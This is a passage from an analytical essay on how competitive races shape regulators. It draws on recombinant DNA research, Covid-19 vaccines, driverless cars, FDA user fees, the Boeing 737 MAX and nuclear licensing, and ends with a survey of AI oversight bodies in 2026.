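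The rules still slowed Harvard. Contaminating a sample is an ordinary accident, and a team with its own laboratory can try again the next week, but Gilbert's team had only one attempt. Harvard also had to satisfy the city of Cambridge, which imposed a moratorium and then, in February 1977, passed an ordinance. Issues in Science and Technology recounts that residents called for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond the federal requirements. But local rules were not the only reason for Harvard's slower progress, because Gilbert also replaced the student who had been trying to get bacteria to make insulin.

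How much the guidelines slowed a team therefore depended mainly on where its DNA came from, and a team that broke them lost little. NIH relaxed the rules in January 1979, after experiments with the common laboratory bacterium *E. coli* had caused no harm. No team had an accident, so it is unclear from the race whether the precautions made anyone safer.

### The vaccine pledge of 2020

Companies developing Covid-19 vaccines had less reason to cut corners than they would in a race with only one winner, because governments ordered doses from several companies in advance and demand exceeded supply for months. Moderna received US authorization one week after Pfizer and its partner BioNTech, but still sold $17.7 billion worth of vaccine in 2021. President Donald Trump had more to gain than the companies did from authorization before November 3, 2020, because he was up for re-election that day.

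In an emergency, the FDA can authorize a product on less evidence than full approval requires. Its use of this power in 2020 had already damaged public trust. In March it authorized hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump had promoted for Covid-19, and in June it withdrew the authorization. In August its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, greatly overstated the benefits of treating patients with blood plasma from people who had recovered, and then apologized. In a September poll by KFF, a health research organization, 62 percent of Americans worried that political pressure would lead the FDA to rush a vaccine. The Pew Research Center found that the share willing to be vaccinated fell from 72 percent in May to 51 percent in September.

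On September 8 the heads of AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi signed a voluntary joint pledge. They promised to seek authorization only after a large trial, designed to meet the requirements of regulators such as the FDA, had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective.

The FDA was meanwhile preparing guidance that set a stricter standard. It wanted companies to follow trial participants for a median of two months after their last dose, so at least half had to reach that point. Serious reactions to vaccines usually appear within about six weeks, and the wait would also show whether protection lasted beyond the first few weeks. The White House held up the guidance for about two weeks. On October 6 the FDA published the requirement anyway, in documents for a meeting of its outside advisers, and the White House then cleared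 the guidance. Trump called it a "political hit job". BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association, had urged the administration to release the guidance.

### Restraint or cover?

Pfizer's chief executive had said the company might know by the end of October whether its vaccine worked. The trial plan allowed a first look at the results after 32 participants had caught Covid-19. In late October, Pfizer and BioNTech dropped this early look after discussions with the FDA. The news site STAT reported that they left samples untested in storage while the discussions continued. When they looked at the results, there were 94 cases, and on November 9 they announced that the vaccine was more than 90 percent effective. They applied for authorization on November 20, once they had enough safety data.

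The two-month rule therefore delayed Pfizer's application by 11 days, counting from the first result, or by a few weeks if Pfizer would otherwise have applied based on an October result. This was a real but small restraint. No company publicly sought authorization before meeting the standard.

The companies had their own reasons to be patient. People who distrusted a vaccine would refuse it, and a dangerous one could damage the reputation of a company's other products. Lawsuits were a weaker deterrent, because US law shielded vaccine makers from most claims. But if one company had waited alone, a rival might have accepted a president's invitation to go early. The FDA's standard removed that possibility. The pledge depended on that standard, since the companies had promised to meet regulators' requirements instead of defining safety themselves. The regulator probably made it safer for most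 of them to wait, as they already wanted to.

AstraZeneca's experience is better evidence that a regulator can restrain a company directly. The company paused its trials on September 6 after a British participant developed a serious neurological illness. Britain's regulator let the British trial resume on September 12, but the FDA kept the American one on hold until October 23. Both regulators were considering the same company, vaccine and illness, so the extra 41 days came largely from their different judgments and the information they demanded. This comparison is fairer than most, but it doesn't show that the FDA's caution prevented any harm.

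Two months of follow-up also could not rule out rare dangers. In April 2021 US officials paused the use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six of about 6.8 million recipients developed an unusual kind of blood clot. One participant in the company's trial had suffered a similar clot the previous October, but a single case could not establish the cause.

### Russia's early registration

Russia's health ministry registered the Sputnik V vaccine on August 11, 2020, after tests on 76 people. The large trial that would normally come before registration began afterward. A state institute had developed the vaccine, and a state fund paid for it and marketed it abroad, so the government regulating the vaccine was also trying to win the race to produce one.

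The vaccine seems to have worked. Its developers reported in The Lancet in February 2021 that it was 91.6 percent effective, although outside scientists questioned inconsistencies in the data. Registering it early saved little time, partly because Russian factories had trouble producing enough doses. Moscow began mass vaccination on December 5, only three days before Britain began giving Pfizer's vaccine. In a February 2021 survey by the Levada Center, a Russian pollster, 62 percent of respondents did not want the vaccine.

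This does not isolate the effect of a weaker regulator. Russia's developers were competing for national prestige as well as sales, and Russians had other reasons to distrust official claims. The American decision also came under political pressure. The Washington Post reported that the White House chief of staff told Hahn on December 11 to authorize Pfizer's vaccine that day or resign. Hahn disputed this account. The FDA's advisers had already voted for authorization, and the agency granted it that night instead of the next morning. The pressure therefore brought authorization forward by a few hours, whereas in September it could have led the agency to authorize a vaccine without most of the safety data.

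### Uber moves to Arizona

In the United States, the federal government sets safety standards for vehicles, while states decide who may drive on their roads. Developers of driverless cars can therefore choose among state regulators. California has required permits for testing since 2014. Companies had to carry insurance, train the people who supervised the cars, and report crashes and each time a person had to take over.

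In December 2016 Uber started carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit, arguing that it did not need one because a person sat behind the wheel. Within a week California cancelled the registrations of all 16 cars, and Uber trucked them to Arizona, which required no special permit. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed the company and criticized California's regulations. Arizona was openly competing with California on regulation, although California's permit cost only $150 and Uber got one the following March.

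Uber was trying to catch up with Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent. The head of Uber's program had called the contest a race in which second place meant losing, in a message that came out in a lawsuit between the companies.

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, and each time it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. It also made no allowance for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected an emergency, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking to avoid reacting to false alarms.

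The person supervising the car was watching a television show on a phone. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one several months earlier. It had also disabled Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking system whenever Uber's software was driving.

The NTSB named the supervisor's inattention as the probable cause. It said Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its staff contributed, as did Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash.

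California's rules might not have prevented the death. The state did not inspect the software or require two people in each car, and Uber held a California permit at the time. One death is far too little evidence for comparing the two states' safety. The crash is better evidence of what can happen when nobody outside a hurried company checks its precautions.

### California suspends Cruise

By 2023 California had let two companies, Waymo and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, run cars in San Francisco with no one at the wheel. On October 2 a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

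Cruise told regulators about the collision but did not clearly tell them about the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise found that employees had played a video of the crash in meetings with officials, sometimes over a poor internet connection, and had relied on it to show the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned about the dragging from another agency. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits because the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented their safety.

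The suspension hurt Cruise much more than fines did. State and federal authorities later fined it about $2.1 million in total, while General Motors spent more than $10 billion on the business. Without its permits, Cruise had to stop service in its main market, and within days it halted driverless operations in every state. Its chief executive resigned in November. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost of expanding and growing competition, so the suspension was probably not the only cause.

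California had more regulatory capacity in this case than Arizona had in 2018, but it still depended heavily on what the company disclosed, and it found the problem after the accident. A strong power to suspend a company can stop it from repeating a mistake, but may do little to prevent the first one unless companies expect the regulator to find out.

### Where companies went next

Companies have continued to take their least supervised work to states with looser rules. Cruise returned to the roads in 2024 with human drivers, starting in Arizona and Texas. In June 2025 Tesla began offering rides in Austin, Texas, with an employee in the passenger seat, but it kept an employee behind the wheel in the San Francisco area, where it had no driverless permit.

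Companies still operate in California despite its stricter rules, because driverless taxis can earn money only where there are passengers. Waymo opened its first fully driverless public service in Arizona, but by late 2025 about 1,700 of its roughly 2,500 cars were in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Texas, one of the states with looser rules, passed a law in 2025 requiring companies to get state authorization before operating driverless vehicles commercially.

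Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). The figure combines data from different states, so it does not show whether California's rules made the cars safer. The data are also too sparse to show much about deaths, because the US rate of about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles would mean only about three deaths over that distance.

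Driverless cars can have a low average crash rate and still make specific dangerous errors. In late 2025 the school district in Austin reported about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. It asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads when children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused, and state law barred cities from regulating driverless cars. Federal regulators opened an investigation, and in December Waymo issued a recall to update its software.

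California could act more directly. On November 11, 2026, it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a stretch closed for construction. One had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026) reported that one of the two recalls still had no fix.

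California's order applied only within the state, but Waymo paused driverless freeway rides throughout the country. It could have kept offering them in Arizona, where Uber had moved its whole test fleet ten years earlier. Waymo had more to lose than Uber, because a serious freeway crash anywhere could have endangered its permits in California, where it had the most cars.

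## How regulators gain and lose capacity

California could order Waymo's cars off its freeways because it had a permit system and officials who used it, while Arizona had no such system when Uber moved its test cars there. Social scientists have several explanations of how governments build and lose this capacity, and each implies something different about regulators of a fast-moving industry.

### Why some agencies grow stronger

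Marver Bernstein's *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) describes the life cycle of a regulatory agency. Reformers campaign, often for twenty years or more, until they win a law. The new agency is inexperienced but eager, and the public supports it. Then voters and legislators lose interest, while the regulated firms keep watching every decision. The agency settles into routine and avoids conflict. In old age it mostly protects the industry, until a scandal starts the cycle again. The theory fits some railroad and transport commissions, but it fits the FDA less well, because Congress gave the agency its strongest powers over new drugs in 1962, 56 years after the first federal drug law.

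Daniel Carpenter explains agencies' autonomy by their reputation rather than their age. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), he examines why the US Post Office and Department of Agriculture gained wide freedom to make policy around 1900 while the Interior Department did not. Officials in the successful departments earned a reputation for competence among groups as different as farmers, merchants and women's organizations, so overruling them was politically damaging. An agency that depends on its reputation will try hardest to avoid the errors its audiences can see.

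A third account is that regulators grow after disasters, as American steamboat, drug and nuclear regulators did. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs argued that public alarm fades once people realize how much they would have to give up for a solution, though the agencies created during the alarm often survive. If so, capacity should jump after disasters and erode slowly between them.

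George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) is the classic statement of capture. A rule may be worth millions to each of a few firms and a few dollars to each of a million customers, so only the firms organize. Stigler expected industries to seek regulation and use it against new competitors. Capture is easy to allege, but Carpenter and David Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that a critic must show that industry pressure moved the regulator away from the public interest, not just that a decision pleased the industry.

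*The Origins of State Capacity* (2009), by Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson, treats the ability to tax and to enforce the law as an investment. A government pays for it now, but a later government, perhaps a hostile one, will control it. Suppose an inspectorate costs 10 to build and will bring the government's supporters 16 in the next term, but nothing if a successor dismantles or misuses it. Building it is worthwhile only if the chance that this doesn't happen is above 62.5 percent. Stable politics raises that chance, and so does a purpose that all parties share. Besley and Persson's main example of such a purpose is defense against a foreign enemy.

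None of these theories was about technology races, but each suggests what one would do to a regulator.

| Account | What builds capacity | What erodes it | Likely effect of a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life cycle | A reform campaign | Fading public interest | Little at first, because new agencies are keen |
| Reputation | Visible competence | Visible failure | Depends on whether the agency is known for caution or for speed |
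| Disasters | Public alarm | Years without accidents | Capacity arrives after the first serious harm |
| Capture | Firms that want protection | Firms that want leniency | Leading firms favor rules that mainly burden newcomers |
| Investment | Shared aims, stable politics | Expected misuse by successors | Less investment if the technology will arrive before the inspectors are trained |

A race between countries complicates the last row. It resembles the foreign threat that makes rival parties agree to strengthen the state, but their shared goal may be to win the race. A government could then become very good at funding and buying the technology while its inspectorate stayed weak.

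### What can be measured

Staff and budgets are the easiest measures of a regulator's capacity, but they mean little unless compared with its workload. An agency with 120 reviewers and 20 applications a year can give each application six reviewer-years. If the staff falls to 90 and a race raises the number of applications to 30, each gets three, so review time per application halves even though the agency has lost only a quarter of its reviewers.

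Counts of inspections and fines are ambiguous, since an agency may issue few fines because firms obey the rules or because it never checks whether they do. Independence is even harder to measure. Researchers can check whether the law protects an agency's leaders from dismissal, but they often learn more by asking staff how frequently managers overrule them.

To compare countries, researchers often use the World Bank's index of government effectiveness, which combines surveys and expert opinions about the quality of public services, the quality of the civil service and its freedom from political pressure. The index covers most of the world, but it measures perceptions of a whole government, so it can't distinguish a country's excellent aviation inspectors from its poor environmental ones. Raters may also be influenced by how rich a country is.

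In November 2026 *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* compared this index with the legal powers that countries have given themselves over false information online. It coded 409 laws, drafts and policies and scored each from 0 to 20. A measure earned points for the range of problems it covered, plus 1 for a power to order corrections, 2 for removing content, 3 for fines and 5 for imprisonment. The correlation between powers and government effectiveness was −0.03, so effectiveness accounts for less than 0.1 percent of the variation in powers. The correlation with the World Bank's measure of regulatory quality was −0.15, or about 2 percent of the variation. Political freedom had a stronger association, at −0.35, and less free countries tended to grant somewhat broader powers.

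Governments with harsh laws on misinformation are therefore no more likely than others to be good at administration. This is useful evidence against judging a government's capacity by its laws, but it is limited evidence about the agencies themselves. The World Bank does not rate the office that enforces a misinformation law, and the dataset includes proposals that nobody enforces. The report also warns that its correlations do not establish causes.

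### Drug companies pay for faster reviews

Money can change an agency's capacity within a few years, but the effect depends heavily on the conditions attached, as American drug review shows. By the early 1990s the FDA had too few reviewers, and companies and patients were complaining about how long reviews took. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 made companies pay a fee with each application. In return, the FDA promised to act on 90 percent of applications within six months for priority drugs and twelve for others, with the twelve later cut to ten. The agency could meet a deadline by approving the drug, refusing it or asking for more evidence.

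The fees sped up drug reviews, as intended. The US General Accounting Office reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. By 2025 a company paid about $4.3 million for an application that included clinical data, and fees covered most of the cost of the drug review program. But for the first ten years the FDA could not spend the fees on monitoring the safety of drugs already on sale, so the new capacity went to reviewing new drugs, as the companies wanted.

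Deadlines also changed how reviewers decided. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals bunched in the last weeks before a deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the final two months had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the FDA's most serious warning. A reviewer who still has doubts as the deadline approaches has to approve the drug, reject it or miss the deadline, and only approval avoids a complaint from the company.

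The result cannot be fully explained by questionable drugs taking longer to review and causing more trouble under any timetable, because the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, which had taken even longer. A more serious weakness is that few drugs are ever withdrawn, so the true ratio for withdrawals could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff replied that they found no significant difference using the agency's own records. Carpenter and other colleagues studied the question again in 2012 and still found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

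Even if the deadline effect is real, the fees may have done more good than harm. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs approved under the system had led to the loss of at most 56,000. The study did not separate the effect of the extra reviewers from that of the deadlines. Congress could have paid for the same reviewers without setting deadlines, and this might have kept much of the speed and avoided the last-minute approvals.

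A company pays its fee whatever the FDA decides and cannot take its application to a more lenient agency, so the fees give the FDA less reason to be lenient than New York's emissions garages had. The industry has influence instead because the law expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the companies that pay the fees.

### How aviation built its regulator

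Early American aviation companies lobbied for the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because crashes were scaring off passengers and insurers. The Act let the government license pilots and certify aircraft. Every manufacturer had to satisfy federal engineers that its design was safe before airlines could use it.

Aviation regulation in the United States expanded after accidents. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, and Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) two years later. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), took over accident investigations, so investigators could criticize the FAA as well as the airlines. In 1976 NASA began collecting confidential reports of mistakes, and the FAA agreed not to punish most pilots who reported their unintentional violations. Officials therefore learned about near misses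 that pilots would have kept quiet about under threat of fines.

From February 2009 until April 2018, no passenger died in a crash of a US airline. But the FAA never had enough engineers to check every part of every design, and it relied on the manufacturers' own engineers. According to Clark and Hadfield, the FAA used to appoint these engineers individually, and they reported directly to it. In the 2000s it began to approve a unit within each company instead, and the company chose and managed the unit's staff.

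### Little sign of a race to the bottom

Will Hunt, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed people in the aviation industry to find out whether competition was pushing companies to adopt AI before it was safe. Gupta (2020) reports in *Research summary* that Hunt found little evidence of this and instead saw a gentle race to the top. Companies were using AI to predict maintenance needs, plan routes and advise staff, but not to take full control of a flight. They also invested in testing without prompting, even though profit margins were thin and automation promised to cut costs. Military aviation was more cautious than commercial aviation.

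One reason is that an accident hurts the whole industry. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its planes were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected so strongly that Airbus withdrew it. They did not want passengers thinking about crashes. Safety is therefore a shared concern, though this isn't quite a race to the top, since the industry was discouraging companies from competing on safety.

Existing certification methods check how a system responds to every possible input, which is impractical for many AI models because a tiny change in the input can change the output. Hunt wrote in Fortune that most manufacturers and air traffic control firms were reluctant to invest heavily before they knew what future rules would require. Andy Taylor of NATS, Britain's air traffic control provider, wanted AI to tell controllers at Heathrow when a runway was clear, and the lack of safety rules was his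 biggest obstacle. Hunt warned that standards could take years or even decades unless regulators got more resources.

These companies wanted a more capable regulator because they could not sell their products without one. The AIA, which represents American aerospace manufacturers, has likewise asked regulators to coordinate their rules on AI and avoid "a global race to the bottom". It also wants them to accept each other's safety findings, so that a company could certify a design once and sell it everywhere. That would save money, but it would make every country dependent on the weakest regulator whose findings it accepted.

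### The 737 MAX

In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its most popular airliner with engines that burned much less fuel. The following July, American Airlines, which had long bought only from Boeing, ordered 260 Airbus planes. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but within weeks it decided instead to put new engines on the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. Airlines keep a fleet for decades and train their pilots for it, so a manufacturer that loses an early order may lose many later ones.

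The larger engines affected how the plane handled, and Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS acted on a reading from only one of the two sensors that measured the angle of the wings to the oncoming air. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered it more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed into the sea with 189 people aboard. On March 10, 2019, the same failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight carrying 157. The two crashes killed all 346 people aboard. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

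The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) says that "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the A320neo led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. AirlineRatings' *Is the US congressional report on the 737 MAX flawed?* calls this the report's most glaring error and criticizes the committee for relying on the general press. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and aircraft makers always face some pressure to compete, but the finding also rests on Boeing's own records. In 2013 employees agreed not to describe MCAS as a new function, because calling it new would raise costs and have "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator.

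#### The regulator inside the company

A Boeing engineer whose job was to represent the FAA was among those who accepted the 2013 decision, and the committee found no evidence that this engineer told the agency. It documented four cases in the MAX program in which such representatives failed to act in the FAA's interest. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who answered reported "undue pressure", and 29 percent feared consequences if they reported it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that delegation had grown until Boeing certified 96 percent of the MAX's parts itself.

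The FAA could not have checked much of this work. Clark and Hadfield cite a 2015 investigation by the Transportation Department's inspector general, which found that one FAA inspector oversaw nearly 400 manufacturing staff acting for the agency and had reviewed the work of nine of them in a year. The FAA's staffing model left out its Boeing office, so the agency could not tell whether that office had enough people.

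FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's own experts, so more inspectors would not have solved everything. The committee found several cases in which specialists judged a Boeing design unsafe and managers sided with the company. It called the result "regulatory capture". By Carpenter and Moss's standard, these cases are much better evidence of capture than thin staffing, which could simply reflect a tight budget. In a 2020 internal survey, 49 percent of the FAA safety staff who responded believed that the agency would not address safety concerns. Brundage and colleagues draw the lesson that a regulator without its own experts can become a rubber stamp, which does not explain the cases the committee found, because the FAA still had experts.

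Penalties were also too small to matter. In 2015 the FAA settled 13 enforcement cases and investigations with Boeing for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if the company broke the agreement. Boeing had made more than $80 billion in gross profit during the period when most of the violations occurred. The market penalty for the MAX was far larger than any the FAA had imposed, at more than $20 billion, but it came only after the fatal crashes.

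Stricter rules might also have helped. Because the FAA treated the MAX as a variant of an old design, the plane did not have to meet some newer requirements, including one for a modern crew-alerting system. An official advisory committee concluded that certifying it as a new aircraft would not have made it safer, but a Boeing engineer who worked on the MAX called that "utterly incorrect". Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the rules. If it did, the rules allowed an unsafe plane to be certified.

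### Hunt's finding and the crashes

Hunt published in August 2020, after both crashes, and treated them as showing how severely the market punishes an unsafe aircraft. The interviews were about AI, whereas MCAS was conventional software that followed fixed instructions. Hunt may therefore have been right about AI in 2020, and the same companies may have been less careful elsewhere. But people in the industry have reason to describe themselves as cautious.

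The more important difference is who controlled approval. A company that wanted to put AI in charge of a flight had no accepted way to certify it, so hurrying would have gained it nothing. Boeing, however, could get the MAX approved quickly by presenting it as a small change to an approved design and having its own employees confirm most of the details. Fear of a crash did not stop Boeing from doing so, perhaps because the people under schedule pressure in 2013 did not believe they were causing one. Shared concern for safety seems to keep companies from taking obvious gambles, such as removing the pilots, but it is less reliable at preventing a series of small decisions that each look harmless. Outsiders can catch those only by examining the design.

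### Reform and the wait for the MAX 10

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which expanded the FAA's authority after a disaster, as Downs would have expected. The act restricted companies' power to certify their own safety-critical systems, gave the FAA a say over who could represent the agency inside a company, and strengthened protection for whistleblowers.

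Competition soon tested the reform. The law barred the FAA from certifying planes without modern crew alerts after December 2022, and Boeing had not finished two MAX models that lacked them. Its chief executive said the company might cancel the larger one, the MAX 10, which was meant to compete with Airbus's best-selling A321neo. Congress removed the deadline but required other safety improvements across the MAX fleet. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX 9 in flight because workers had not replaced four bolts. The FAA then limited how many MAX planes Boeing could build each month, and it raised that limit in October 2025.

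The FAA certified the MAX 10 on October 20, 2026, after a five-year wait, according to Werner (2026) in *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery*. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, reports that it was the first airliner to pass under the full requirements of the 2020 law, after nearly 1,000 test flights. The plane has an improved system for detecting false readings of the kind that set off MCAS. Airlines must bring existing MAX planes up to the new requirements by October 2029, more than ten years after the second crash.

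The FAA did not rush to certify the MAX 10, even though Boeing had 1,555 orders for the plane and each month of waiting was expensive. This is good evidence that the agency recovered some capacity to resist commercial pressure, but weaker evidence about how long the recovery will last. In September 2025, before certifying the MAX 10, the FAA let Boeing resume signing off on some of its own finished planes.

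### Nuclear licensing against the clock

While the FAA was becoming slower and more independent, the US government pushed its nuclear regulator, the NRC, in the opposite direction. On May 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed executive orders meant to expand nuclear power quickly, partly to supply AI data centers. One order directed the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, reconsider its radiation standards, rewrite its rules and cut staff, though it allowed some licensing teams to grow. In it, Trump complained that only two reactors authorized since 1978 had entered commercial operation.

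Licensing was only part of the reason. Demand for reactors had collapsed in the 1970s, and the two plants at Vogtle in Georgia spent less than four years in licensing. The first then took more than eleven years to build. Still, a small company developing an unfamiliar reactor can run out of money during a long review, and the NRC charges applicants by the hour.

The commission also lost independence. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of its members, Christopher Hanson, and the White House gained the power to review the commission's rules. The Financial Times reported that almost 200 staff had left the NRC that year. The FDA's deadlines had come with drug company fees that paid for more reviewers, but the NRC was given deadlines while its staff was shrinking.

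A second order created a way around the commission by directing the Department of Energy to authorize test reactors outside the national laboratories. The goal was for at least three to reach criticality, the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, by July 4, 2026. In August 2025 the department chose 11 projects from ten companies. It was both promoting these reactors and judging their safety, a dual role the Atomic Energy Commission also had until 1974. In January 2026 NPR reported that the department had rewritten its safety requirements, removing hundreds of pages, and had shared the new version with the companies but not the public.

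One company, Valar Atomics, announced as early as November 2025 that it had reached criticality, using a test core at a Nevada center run by Los Alamos National Laboratory. The core produced almost no heat. A reactor can reach criticality at almost zero power, so meeting the July target would not show that a design could run safely at full power or that the department had reviewed it well.

The NRC meanwhile showed that careful review could be faster. In December 2025 its staff finished the safety review for TerraPower's Wyoming reactor in 18 months instead of the planned 27, and the commission issued a construction permit in March 2026. TerraPower had discussed the design with the agency for years before applying. The reviewers were experienced and knew the applicant, so the case is weak evidence of how the agency would cope with many new designs and fewer people.

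Developers disagreed about NRC licensing. TerraPower worked through the process, while Valar and another start-up, Last Energy, joined several states in suing to exempt small reactors from it. A company that has invested in meeting a requirement has less to gain from abolishing it, because its rivals would then avoid the expense.

### When firms want a stronger regulator

Companies in a hurry often want an agency that can approve products sooner, but they have less reason to want one that is better at finding faults. Suppose four extra reviewers cost $1 million a year and bring a developer's approval forward by a month. If a month's lead is worth $2 million, the developer would be willing to pay for them, and it would pay more in a more intense race. Drug companies struck roughly this bargain in 1992.

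Now suppose the $1 million pays for four inspectors who look for hidden dangers. The developer gains only if they prevent an accident at a rival that would damage the whole industry. If such an accident would cost the developer $100 million in lost sales, and the inspectors make it 2 percentage points less likely, their work is worth $2 million to the developer. But if they also delay its product by a month while its rivals carry on, the developer loses another $2 million and will oppose them. If they delay every competitor equally, the developer keeps its competitive position and can still support them.

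Competition is therefore more likely to strengthen a regulator when customers blame the whole industry for one company's accident and when inspection constrains every competitor. Both conditions held for the airlines and aircraft makers of 1926. The first also held for Boeing, but each extra month spent scrutinizing the MAX would have helped Airbus, which was already selling its new aircraft. A trailing company has the most to gain from a lenient regulator, even in an industry that depends on public trust.

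Companies that need an agency's approval also have a reason to support its budget, as did drug makers and firms hoping to use AI in air traffic control. They lose that reason when they can get approval from their own employees, as Boeing largely could, or from a second agency, as reactor developers could after 2025.

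## What AI regulators can do at the end of 2026

Frontier developers, the companies training the most capable AI models, have less reason than drug makers to want a well-staffed regulator, because they don't need government approval to release a model in the United States or Europe. Some of the bodies that oversee them can compel companies to act but do little testing, while others test models but depend on companies to share them.

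### Regulators that can compel companies

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the broadest legal powers of any Western regulator over frontier developers. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the office works. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the office when it expects a model still in training to pass a threshold of computing power, so the office learns about some models before anyone can buy them. The office can investigate developers, restrict a model's sale or order a recall.

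A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can meet their duties, including by reporting on each model's tests and safeguards. Twenty-four developers have signed it, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta has refused. The code lets developers choose the measures they consider "appropriate", as long as they justify the choice. To challenge that justification, the office needs experts who understand the model about as well as its developer.

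The office's power to fine these developers took effect on August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with sales of €30 billion could owe €900 million. Suppose that breaking a rule would give this developer a month's lead worth €100 million. The maximum fine would deter it if the chance of having to pay it were above about 11 percent.

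California's maximum fine is far too small to offset a €100 million gain. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, so a developer certain to pay that fine once would still keep about €99 million. The law also doesn't require models to pass any test before release.

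The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has no statute written for frontier AI, but it can demand documents and testimony. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began that summer. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reported that the FTC wanted records on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) reported that the agency then sought testimony from Anthropic executives and told the company that people at other AI firms had received similar demands.

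The FTC is relying on its power over unfair or deceptive practices. A company that promises its customers a safety test and then skips it may have deceived them. The FTC can therefore give some legal force to a voluntary commitment, but this also gives companies a reason to promise less. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It has to obtain an order, and can then seek fines if the company breaks it.

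The FTC requested $383.6 million and 1,100 staff for the 2026 fiscal year. Those resources cover everything from mergers to telephone fraud, so the totals are a poor measure of its expertise in AI. Its independence also weakened when President Donald Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025.

China checks many AI services before release. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. By March 31, 2025, the authorities had registered 346 services. The tests mostly concern what a system will write, including politically forbidden content, and the rules exempt research not offered to the public. Regulators can therefore stop a product from launching, but this system gives them little control over how companies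 race to develop AI in their laboratories.

### Bodies that test models

The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. It had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, and it has priority access to national supercomputers. It cannot demand a model from a developer or block a release.

The British institute's American counterpart has the same legal weakness and much less money. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 8, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British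 institute's.

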